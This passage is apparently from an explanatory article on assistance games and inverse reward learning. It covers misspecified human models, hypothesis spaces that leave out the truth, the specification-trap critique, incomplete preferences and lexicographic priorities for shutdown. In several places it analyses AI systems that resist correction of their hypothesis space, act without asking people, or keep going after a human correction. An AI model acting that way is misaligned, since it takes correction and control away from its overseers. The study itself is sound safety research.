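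Skalse and Abate object to two parts of this analysis. The proof assumes that only one reward parameter fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. It also measures error by the numerical distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when the robot has the person's preferences backwards. For example, if coffee is worth 0.01 to the person and tea is worth −0.01, a robot that swaps the two values makes only a small numerical error.

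Both sets of theorems can be true because they answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether at least one possible reward function leads to a large error, while Hong and colleagues ask about the average error for a smooth, well-behaved human model. Designers could avoid many of the bad cases by leaving strange reward functions out of Θ, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but they have to keep the true one. The party-goer's reward function isn't especially strange, and a robot that excluded it would never learn about the hangover.

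Robots can also be wrong about what options a person had. For example, someone may have made tea only because the coffee had run out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showing that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic.

### Should the robot assume that people are teaching?

A robot's designer has to decide whether the robot should interpret human actions literally or as lessons. Milli and Dragan compared the mistake of taking a teacher's actions literally with the mistake of treating someone's actions as lessons when that person isn't teaching.

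In their example, the robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching walks on the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, now assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain that it's forbidden, and may be wrong if the person was just walking.

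Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared reward, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A pragmatic robot with a human who teaches
2. A literal robot with a human who teaches
3. A literal robot with a human who doesn't teach
4. A pragmatic robot with a human who doesn't teach

The proof uses three comparisons. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with one as the literal robot does. When the robot is literal, teaching is by definition at least as good as not teaching. The literal robot is the best response to someone who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well with that person as the pragmatic robot does. Reading a teacher literally is therefore never worse than reading a non-teacher pragmatically.

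They also tested the robots on recordings from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Half of the task conditions rewarded people only for their own score. In the other half, people were told that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. The robots had to work out which colours were safe.

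As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't significant.

One reason is that people asked to teach didn't all teach as the model predicted. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so the real participants must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

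Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answered in 2026 that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. Their block game shows what the two sides are comparing. If the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of 0.25, and the human makes no errors, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human who doesn't teach | 75% | 62.5% |
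| Human who teaches | 75% | 100% |

The literal robot builds only the tall shape, and the pragmatic robot misreads people who want that shape but happen to start at the side. These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the pragmatic robot does better on average once more than a third of users teach. A user who gets the wrong shape from it can also learn to start with the top block next time, a remedy that users of the literal robot don't have.

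This control is useful only if people can work out how to use it. The block game has two signals to learn. Participants in the grid experiment had to teach the robot something harder, and many didn't do so in the expected way. The literal reading seems safer for a robot that meets strangers, while the pragmatic reading offers more benefit when a robot has a regular user.

### Can data supply the human model?

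*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists adding known biases by hand and learning from data as two ways to improve a human model. But learning a model that predicts people better may not help the robot. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted participants' routes far better than either model alone, yet giving it to the pragmatic robot didn't improve the robot's guesses.

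They prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. Their example works equally well in the kitchen. Over nine mornings, someone wants coffee three times and tea six times:

| | Opens left cupboard | Fills kettle | Opens right cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mornings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea mornings | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B is the same for coffee but wrongly says that a tea drinker fills the kettle two thirds of the time and opens the right cupboard one third of the time. The recorded actions are four times as likely under A as under B. But suppose the robot starts each morning at even odds. When the person fills the kettle, A leaves the odds even, while B gives tea a probability of 2/3, which is closer to the truth. Over the nine mornings, the probability of guessing every drink correctly is 0.125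 with A and 0.148 with B. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure.)

Model B does better only because its error offsets another one. The robot assumes that this person wants coffee and tea equally often, but they want tea twice as often. With the right prior, model A does better at both tasks. The example shows that correcting one part of a faulty model can make the whole worse, but it isn't an argument against accurate models.

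The bigger obstacle is that researchers cannot separate the planner from the reward function using behavioural data alone. They get round this by assigning the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues gave their Minecraft players a blueprint, and participants in the grid experiment earned two cents a point. When the goal is known, the recordings show how people pursue it, and researchers can use a model fitted to them to infer goals that other people have not revealed. This relies on the modest normative assumption that participants wanted to do the task they were given. AssistanceZero's success with 16 new players suggests that the assumption was good enough for building houses.

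Fitted models therefore meet the objection for tasks like these, where somebody can set the goal and check the result. They are much less help with the preferences Russell has in mind, which cover whole futures. No experimenter can assign someone a view about how to spend their life and then record how they act on it. A model fitted to block-building would have to carry over to such choices, where people may make quite different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

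## Can uncertainty over reward functions express doubt about reward functions?

A better human model helps only if the robot's hypothesis space, Θ, contains something close to what the person wants. Before a CIRL game begins, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix the members of Θ, the rule that turns each θ into a reward, and the prior probability of each θ. Critics object that a robot built this way always assumes that a person has a reward function and can only be uncertain about which one.

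The argument is short:

1. Every θ in Θ stands for a reward function of one fixed form.
2. The robot's probabilities over Θ add up to one at the start, and Bayes' rule rescales them to one after each observation.
3. Whatever the person does, the robot therefore remains certain that one of these reward functions is theirs.

This certainty can be wrong in two ways. The designer may have left the right reward function out of Θ, which could be fixed by adding it. Or the person may not have a reward function at all. For example, they may be unable to rank a job abroad against living near an ailing parent, yet not find the two equally good. Adding more reward functions to Θ can't capture that possibility, because each one either ranks one option above the other or scores them equally.

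### A million to one for a wrong hypothesis

Suppose an assistant fetches drinks for someone, and its Θ has only two members, a preference for coffee and a preference for tea. In its model, a person who prefers coffee chooses it 80% of the time, and a person who prefers tea chooses coffee 20% of the time. The assistant starts at even odds and treats the less likely choices as slips. In fact, this person always drinks coffee at work and tea at home.

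The assistant watches 30 choices at work and 20 at home. Each coffee multiplies the odds of "prefers coffee" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tea divides them by 4. The odds are then

4³⁰ / 4²⁰ = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 to 1.

With the rewards from the kitchen example, a robot stops asking once it is more than 0.8 confident, so this assistant stopped asking long ago. It wrongly brings coffee every evening. If the person asks for tea, the odds fall to 4⁹, about 262,000 to 1, and the assistant treats the request as another slip.

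The mistake persists because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. "Prefers coffee" gives the full record of 50 choices a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a fair coin would give it about 68 times as much. The assistant is almost certain of a hypothesis that predicts this person worse than a coin toss, because its only alternative predicts them even worse. The low total probability of the record is a sign that neither hypothesis fits, but the rescaling step divides by that total, so the final probabilities don't reflect it.

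More data of the same kind makes matters worse. After 100 choices in the same proportions, the odds are about a trillion to one. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a learner with a misspecified set of models ends up believing the ones that are least wrong on average. They call a set misspecified if, for some action, even its best model predicts the consequences imperfectly, with the error measured by KL divergence.

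Xu and colleagues study AI systems with faulty models of the world, not assistants that learn preferences, but the mathematics is the same. They also describe how a faulty model can persist because the learner's own actions determine what it observes. If the assistant brings coffee without asking and the person drinks it out of politeness, the assistant sees no evidence against its belief.

### The specification trap

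*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), an essay that first appeared in December 2025, states the criticism most fully. It criticises every method that optimises towards a fixed representation of human values, including RLHF, written constitutions and assistance games. The argument has three premises.

The oldest objection draws on David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not by themselves settle what ought to be. The same recorded choice may come from a deep conviction, a whim, going along with others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what the machine does later. An assistance game infers values from choices by assuming that the person has a utility function, and Spizzirri objects that this assumption is itself a claim about values.

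The next premise is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no right weights to find. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If Berlin is right, the "true utility function" that the assistant in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist.

The last premise is that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit some situations that the machine itself helps to create. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval, before it does anything important. Over time, users grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" could now mean any explicit approval or only approval free of manipulation, and the encoding doesn't specify which because nobody needed the distinction when they wrote it. Spizzirri calls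 this the extended frame problem, after an old puzzle in AI about how a reasoner can know what an action changes and what it doesn't.

Researchers have partial remedies for each problem, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies interfere with one another. Collecting richer data on behaviour helps only if the behaviour reflects coherent values, which Berlin denies. Keeping several objectives is compatible with Berlin's view, but the meaning of those objectives changes as the machine changes the world.

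Spizzirri does not object to specifying values as such. The fault lies in *closure*, the point at which a specification stops being revised by the process it governs. Many people would reply that developers can simply keep updating their systems, so the essay distinguishes three levels of updating:

| Level | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-closure | Developers replace the specification on a schedule | The target between replacements |
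| Continuous parameter updating | The model's weights change while people use it | The objective that the updates serve |
| Constitutive developmental coupling | Values, and the concepts behind them, form and change through interaction with people | No target of any kind |

Only the last level avoids optimising against a fixed target. Retraining every hour instead of every month keeps the target more current, but the system still optimises against a fixed target between retrainings.

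Spizzirri calls Russell's proposal "a genuine structural improvement" over standard IRL, because a machine that is uncertain about human values has a reason to accept correction. But the machine's uncertainty is only over which utility function the person has, "not over whether utility functions are the right representational framework". Spizzirri also accepts closed specifications for tools that do a narrow job under outside supervision. An assistant that only fetched drinks would presumably be such a tool, so the dispute is about systems that act independently and change the world they work in.

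### Adding the missing hypotheses

The drinks assistant failed because its designer forgot that preferences can depend on place. Suppose instead that Θ has four members, one for each combination of a drink at work and a drink at home, and that reliability is still 80%. The 50 recorded choices are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely under "coffee at work, tea at home" as under "coffee everywhere". Even if the designer had thought the first pattern absurd and given it a prior probability of one in a million, it would now be about a million times as likely as "coffee everywhere".

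Russell's advice to give every logically possible preference some probability is therefore a good answer to ordinary omissions, because evidence can raise even a tiny prior probability. But the designer has to write the possibilities down in a form a computer can handle, and may leave some out. A designer who remembers to include place may still forget that the person drinks tea when they have a cold.

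In the open-universe assistance games of Ma and colleagues, the assistant can add goals to the list during use. For example, it could add "tea at home" in the middle of a conversation.

The assistant's reward is still the number of current goals it satisfies, and no conversation can change this rule. A vanilla cake that serves 12 but contains dairy scores two out of three, as does a dairy-free cake for 12 in the wrong flavour, although the first mistake is much worse for a guest with a dairy allergy. Ma and colleagues say that their framework extends to richer specifications, and a designer could add weights. The assistant would then be uncertain about the weights but still certain that a weighted sum was the right way to combine the goals.

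### What a reward function cannot express

Some preferences do not fit the form of reward that CIRL uses, even when they are perfectly clear. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. In their setup, a designer, Alice, chooses a reward function to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of situations and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

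To adapt one of their examples, suppose someone has a drink in the morning and another in the afternoon, and wants one coffee and one tea in either order. The state is only the time of day. Let a and b be the rewards for coffee and tea in the morning, and c and d the rewards for coffee and tea in the afternoon, after discounting.

| Day | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then tea | Yes | a + d |
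| Tea, then coffee | Yes | b + c |
| Coffee twice | No | a + c |
| Tea twice | No | b + d |

The scores of the two acceptable days add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable days. The acceptable days therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable days tie for the best score, the unacceptable days must tie with them.

This limits what a reward function can express more than what a robot can do. A robot can serve both drinks if it is rewarded for bringing coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. But if the person gets their own tea in the morning, the robot will still bring tea in the afternoon.

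Abel and colleagues tested how often such cases occur by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no matching reward function, and the proportion grew when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also found fast algorithms that produce a matching reward function or detect that none exists. A designer who can state a task exactly can therefore check whether a reward function of this form can express it, but in an assistance game the robot is supposed to find out what the task is.

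Another of their theorems shows that a task may be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function expressing it in both. This matters for robots that learn in one place and work in another, because Alice would need to know which environment Bob will face to choose a reward function.

Including the morning drink in the state solves the problem in the drinks example, because the reward for afternoon tea can then depend on whether the person has already had tea. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the negative results apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same states used to describe the environment. Some of the counterexamples are also less worrying than others, such as one where the task distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

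Designers could also replace the single number with several. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some reward with several components characterises it, though the paper gives no algorithm for finding that reward. Spizzirri objects that a machine with several objectives still has to choose one action, and that without weights it must either choose arbitrarily or leave the choice to a human. This objection matters little when all the options are acceptable, because a person who is happy with either order of drinks loses nothing if the robot tosses a coin. It matters more when every option means giving up something important.

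### A hypothesis space that fits everything

If the state can include the morning's drink, it can include everything that has ever happened. Θ can then include degenerate reward functions of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong described, which give 1 for whatever the person would do after a given history and 0 for anything else. Someone who always does the same thing after the same history maximises a reward of this kind, however strange their habits are. If Θ contained all such functions, one of them would fit the behaviour of anyone the robot met.

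It would not learn anything either. Of the functions that fit the record of 50 drinks, half reward coffee next and half reward tea. A robot that started by treating all the functions as equally likely would give coffee and tea even odds for the 51st drink, just as it did for the first. The functions also take far too much memory, since 50 choices between two drinks can be made in about 10¹⁵ ways. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their study partly because the number of possible histories makes such rewards doubtful targets for learning.

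A prior that favours simple patterns, such as choosing the same drink in the same place, would let the robot learn again. If the prior also gave a little weight to every pattern that a computer program could generate, the robot would eventually predict the person well. No real machine could do the full calculation, but approximations might be useful.

Even then, the robot would have learned only what the person does. If they regularly burn their tongue by drinking too soon, the reward function that fits their behaviour rewards them for it. The claim that everybody maximises some reward function is true in this sense, but only because it doesn't distinguish mistakes from other actions. A useful Θ has to exclude some possibilities, and the structural criticism applies to whatever it excludes.

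### Checking the model from outside

The assistant cannot represent the possibility that both of its hypotheses are wrong, but its designer can test for it. If the person preferred coffee and chose it 80% of the time, a record of 50 choices should include about 40 coffees, and only about one such record in a thousand would include 30 or fewer. A designer who saw 30 or fewer could conclude that Θ was inadequate and look for the missing feature. The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed for obedient robots is a similar kind of check.

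The robot has no incentive to allow this check. It is certain that the truth is in Θ, so it expects no improvement from a revision, and it expects a loss if the revision takes time or leads it to bring tea in the evening. In the off-switch game, uncertainty about θ gave the robot a reason to let people correct it, but it has no comparable reason to let them correct Θ. Designers have to protect their ability to revise Θ in some other way, such as the small, separately verified shutdown module that Carey suggested.

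Spizzirri would count a designer's revision as periodic re-closure, since the robot optimises against a fixed Θ until the next revision. That description is correct, but it doesn't show that the arrangement fails. The robot and its designers together can express a doubt that the robot cannot express alone. Whether this is good enough depends on how much damage the robot can do between revisions and whether anyone notices that a revision is needed.

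### A robot that notices when nothing fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a partial check on whether its hypotheses can explain a person's behaviour. Designers who use a Boltzmann-rational human model usually fix the person's reliability, β, in advance. In this paper, the robot estimates β together with the reward parameters, θ. If the person's behaviour looks almost random under every θ, the robot concludes that none of the reward functions it is considering explains the behaviour.

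The drinks assistant example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the assistant initially considers two values of β equally likely. At the higher value, people choose their preferred drink 80% of the time, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The table gives the assistant's beliefs after the original 50 choices, and after a different set of 50 in which the person spent more time at work.

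| | 30 at work, 20 at home | 40 at work, 10 at home |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in coffee, with β fixed at the higher value | 99.9999% | almost exactly 100% |
| Belief in coffee, with β estimated | 50.4% | 99.99% |
| Probability that β = 0 | 99.3% | 0.01% |

In the first case, the robot's million-to-one certainty about the drink returns to roughly even odds, and the robot is almost sure that it cannot explain the choices. In the second case, the person has the same habits, but the wrong hypothesis predicts the observed 40 coffees in 50, so the robot is confidently wrong. A designer who only counted coffees would not notice the error either. They would have to compare the choices at work with those at home, which requires suspecting that place matters.

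Bobu and colleagues found the same strengths and weaknesses with a real robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered only three features: efficiency, closeness to the table, and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their body, a goal that was not in Θ, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis, as intended.

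Then the starting position changed, and some of the movements people made to protect their body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that they cared about the laptop. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured moving it down at once, so a single demonstration could look unreliable even though Θ contained the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations corrected this.

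In a further study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. Some corrections concerned the angle of the cup, which the robot had no feature for. A robot with a fixed β misinterpreted these as corrections to the distance to the table and changed its behaviour accordingly. The robot that estimated β did significantly better with these corrections and about equally well with those it had features for. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the robot that estimated β.

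A robot that cannot explain a correction still needs a rule for what to do next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the correction and carry on. Expected reward alone may not favour asking, because a robot that also applies β = 0 to the person's answers will expect them to be random. Ignoring the correction prevents the robot from learning something false, but it is dangerous when people may need to stop the robot, so stopping is the safer response to a low β. For example, someone might push the arm away from their body, and a robot that carried on would disregard their good reason because its designer had not included distance from people in its model.

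The method does not let the robot doubt that the person has a reward function. Bobu and colleagues assume that people have a consistent preference ordering, which some cost function could in principle express. A low β can mean that Θ lacks the right function, that no such function exists, or that the person was careless, and the robot cannot tell which from β alone. They also warn that a bad fit becomes harder to detect as Θ grows, because a richer set of hypotheses can explain almost any single input. Enlarging Θ to include the right function therefore makes it harder to notice if that function is still missing, at least until the robot has seen a lot of varied behaviour.

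### What follows from the criticism

The three-step argument at the start of this section is valid, and none of these replies refutes it. Inside a CIRL game, no evidence can make the robot doubt that the person has a reward function of the assumed form. But every Bayesian model has this kind of limit. A program that forecasts rain may forecast well even though it cannot revise its assumptions about the atmosphere. The limit does harm only where people's preferences differ from every member of Θ in ways that matter, and the argument doesn't show how often that happens.

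Spizzirri uses Berlin's critique to fill this gap. The essay first treats the critique as having shown that the utility-function assumption is false, and only later makes the weaker claim that no utility function can completely represent human values if Berlin is correct. Its support for the stronger claim is mainly the influence of Berlin's position and examples such as content moderation, where free expression conflicts with safety. Such conflicts show that choices can be painful, but a person can rank the options and still find the ranking hard to live with. Whether a utility function can represent human values therefore needs separate evidence.

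The claim that the remedies undermine one another is also unproven. Spizzirri acknowledges this and leaves open whether an undiscovered closed method could avoid all three problems. As evidence that the danger is real, the essay cites tests in which language models misbehaved more when they had tools and could act independently. Those models were not playing assistance games and had no explicit uncertainty about a user's reward. Such tests cannot show that closure caused the misbehavior without an open system for comparison.

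The proposed alternative is even harder to assess. Spizzirri calls a system closed if both its objective and its value concepts are fixed while it operates, and open only if it can revise both. The assistant of Ma and colleagues falls in between, because it can adopt a new concept from a conversation but its objective is always the number of satisfied goals. Whether a system counts as open also depends on the level of description. A CIRL robot updates its estimate of the reward with every observation, but the rule for updating it stays the same. An open system running on a computer would presumably also follow a fixed rule for revising its values, so a critic could call it closed at that level.

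Spizzirri lists four signs by which an open system could be recognised:

- It keeps responding to moral reasons when circumstances change.
- It settles conflicts between values case by case, without a fixed ranking.
- It revises its concepts when new moral categories appear.
- It resists manipulation and does not drift towards goals that merely serve itself.

These are reasonable things to want, and researchers could test some of them, for instance by training an assistant on the simple idea of consent and seeing whether it later learns to distinguish manipulated approval. But the essay describes no such experiment in detail, and it acknowledges that methods for examining a model's internals cannot yet measure these properties in the most advanced systems.

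Spizzirri does state that the paper's main claim would be refuted by a closed system that stays robustly aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. But the paper's definition of robust alignment requires a system to keep "the same underlying normative commitments" in new situations, while an open system is supposed to develop its values. A fair comparison would need a way to tell which commitments are underlying and which may change. Spizzirri lists the difference between healthy development and drift as an open question, and concedes that the objection that the paper offers a placeholder instead of a solution "has force". Later papers in the same research programme are meant to supply an architecture and tests. Until then, an experimenter who saw an open system change its values would have no agreed way to decide whether it had learned something or drifted.

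## Do human values have the form of a reward function?

A CIRL robot is certain that people have reward functions, and this certainty does harm only if human values sometimes lack that form. If Berlin was right that some values have no common measure, then the options in some choices have no ranking for a robot to discover. Philosophers have looked for such choices in ordinary life.

### Two careers without a ranking

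Incommensurable things "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*), though philosophers use the word for many loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, revised 2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

Having several values is not enough to produce such a pair. People care about both the price and the taste of coffee, yet they choose between brands easily. Berlin's view therefore makes incommensurability possible but doesn't prove that it exists.

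A stronger case comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone able to succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Philosophers call his reasoning the *small-improvement argument*:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. The original two careers were therefore not equally good. If they had been, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other.

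No single utility function fits these judgements. Suppose music is worth 6. By step 1, law is worth neither more nor less, so it must also be worth 6. But then the better-paid version is worth more than 6, which contradicts step 3.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better and we just don't know which. John Broome and others think "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be neither true nor false that music is the better career. Ruth Chang accepts the argument but thinks the careers can still be comparable. She calls them *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom was more creative than the other. Mozart was clearly more creative than some bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo, and Chang finds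 it implausible that one small step in the series makes comparison with Mozart impossible.

For an assistant, these views differ mainly in whether asking more questions would help. If a ranking exists but nobody knows it, the person might find it by learning what a clarinettist's life is like, and a CIRL robot has reason to look for it. On the other views, no number of questions will settle which career is better.

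Raz also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. If a stranger offers someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, that person will probably be indignant. Raz explains this by saying that people who would put a price on companionship are not capable of having it. Yet the same person might accept a month's paid work abroad. A robot that used that decision to infer a price for a month apart would misunderstand why they refused the stranger. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

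These arguments are about which option is better, whereas a reward function in CIRL represents what a person prefers. The small-improvement argument also works for preferences, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958. Someone has *incomplete preferences* if they have no preference between law and music, and still have none when one of them pays slightly more. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

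### Several utility functions for one person

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. Suppose someone cares about security and artistry, and we score each career once for each:

| Career | Security | Artistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Better-paid law | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Lawyer for an orchestra | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The person prefers one career to another only if the first scores higher on both functions. They therefore prefer the better-paid legal career to the other one, but they don't rank either against music, as in Raz's example.

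This is different from a CIRL robot's uncertainty. Suppose a robot thinks one of the two functions is the person's true utility, gives each even odds, and has to choose between law and music. It maximises the average of the two functions, so it picks music. If the legal job then comes with a small pay rise, it picks law. The pay rise settles the choice for the robot, though it didn't for the person. If a thousand people had these scores, the robot would send all of them into the same career. Further evidence about which function is true can't correct this, because both are true.

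A robot that knows it is dealing with a set can do several things:

- It can remove every career that another one beats on both functions, and let the person choose from the rest. Here it would remove only the original legal career.
- It can keep only the careers that come top on at least one function. This leaves a shorter list, but it drops the orchestra's lawyer, which many people would consider the best compromise.
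- It can leave things as they are until the person decides.
- It can pick one of the remaining options at random, which is reasonable for small matters.

### What happens when people have to choose

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies how a robot should learn from a person with several utility functions. It uses a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here the private information is the human's utilities, and the message is a list of their past choices. The robot uses the list to update its belief about the utilities. It then finds a new option and either carries it out, keeps the status quo, or lets the human decide.

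For a human with a single utility function, they recover the off-switch result that a robot loses nothing by deferring if the human makes no mistakes. They then ask what happens if the human has two utility functions but must always say which option is better, as RLHF usually requires of its raters.

In their model, the human combines the two functions using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. In the career example, suppose the weight on security averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person chooses law over music when the weight is above 5/9, about 29% of the time, and better-paid law over music when it is above 4/9, about 71% of the time. Benavoli and his co-authors prove that a robot that assumes a single utility function will see this person as prone to error, even though the person has made no mistakes and always prefers better-paid law to law.

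This misreading can stop the robot from asking. Suppose the person is a musician, and the robot is certain that their utility is the average of the two scores. Moving them to better-paid law without asking is worth 6.5. If it asks, they agree 71% of the time, so asking is worth

0.71 × 6.5 + 0.29 × 6 = 6.36.

The robot therefore makes the move without asking. As in the off-switch game, a robot with no uncertainty never defers to someone who appears to make errors, but an uncertain robot may defer.

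A careful designer could detect the misreading. If random error of a fixed size explained why the person picks better-paid law over music only 71% of the time, they would also pick the worse-paid legal job over the better-paid one about 13% of the time. But they never do, and their choices vary only when the two functions conflict.

The proposed remedy is to let people say that they can't choose. In one simulation, a program used 100 choices of this kind among 60 options to recover both hidden utility functions, but only up to a change of scale that preserves the order of the options. For example, one option scored 9.47 and 3.05 on the two functions, and another scored 9.1 and 8.88. Choosing the second gives up very little on one function and gains a lot on the other, but a program that has only the order can't measure either difference. It can only show the person that there is a trade-off.

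The paper also claims that once people can decline to choose, deferring to a rational human is again never worse on every utility function than acting alone. Benavoli and colleagues say that this holds only when one option is better on every function, and that otherwise the robot stays undecided. But sometimes the robot prefers not to ask. Suppose a new job would change a person's security by +10 and their artistry by −1, or the other way round. The person knows which, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. In the model, the human keeps the status quo unless the new option is better on both functions, so they would turn the job down in either case. But by the robot's estimate, the job adds 4.5 on average to both functions, so the robot does better by accepting it for them than by asking. The proof treats each function separately, as if the person could take the higher score on each,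 but they have to accept or refuse the whole job.

The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed a similar puzzle in 2010, involving two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives a better-paid law career on heads and a better-paid music career on tails. The second gives a music career at ordinary pay on heads and a law career at ordinary pay on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are unranked, but Hare argues that we should still take the gamble with the better pay. If he is right, an assistant can have good reason to act on an average that the person would not endorse if they knew the outcome.

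### A priority that no weight can express

Some preferences are complete and still don't fit an ordinary utility function. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that should always put a shutdown instruction ahead of its tasks. Suppose it gets a bonus of 25 for obeying, and each task it abandons would have earned 10. The bonus is enough if the robot has two tasks but not if it has three, and any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every plan that earns it has the same infinite value, so the robot can't rank those plans.

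They propose a *lexicographic utility*, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares plans by whether they follow the instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" in the paper's title means that no number of smaller gains adds up to the larger one. Nayebi's list of weighted goals achieves a similar result with ordinary numbers by capping the reward for the task.

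Strict priorities work best for instructions that are clear and easy to check. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else could never drive to fetch coffee, because every drive risks a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave the implementation of their utility system to future work.

### Preferences formed when someone asks

The person choosing between law and music has definite scores for security and artistry, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often work out what they prefer only when they face a choice. They cite research by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, among others.

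Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to compare a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If people based both answers on a fixed value for each bet, they would favor the same bet both times. The effect of social security numbers on what people will pay for chocolate is further evidence that the method of asking influences the answer.

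People may still have had a stable preference beforehand and expressed it badly when they had to name a price. Behaviour alone can't easily distinguish this from having had no preference, just as it can't separate a person's reward function from their biases. Either way, an assistant that asks "which would you like?" may reach a different conclusion from one that asks "how much would you pay?"

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

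1. *Evaluate*: the person judges the options by separate concepts, such as security, beauty or health.
2. *Commensurate*: they weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can in the situation, and may leave some options unranked.
3. *Decide*: they act on the resulting ranking, even if it is incomplete.

A robot that learned the concepts could better predict how people would respond to new options. For example, two people may both prefer music to law, one because they love performing and the other because they hate offices. A robot would need to know these reasons, not just the shared preference, to predict that both would probably refuse a desk job at an orchestra. However, choices alone may reveal too little about what concepts like "helpful" mean to people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using language models to supply rough meanings, since these models have learned from text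 how people use such words.

Constructed preferences cause trouble for CIRL because it assumes the human knows θ from the start. Suppose an assistant asks someone what they really want, and they say money, then confirm it when asked if they are sure. A robot that assumes people know their own reward function now has little reason to ask again. But the person probably had ordinary life in mind, where money brings comfort and respect. A better assistant would ask about cases where money brings neither, such as being rich with nothing to buy and despised by everyone.

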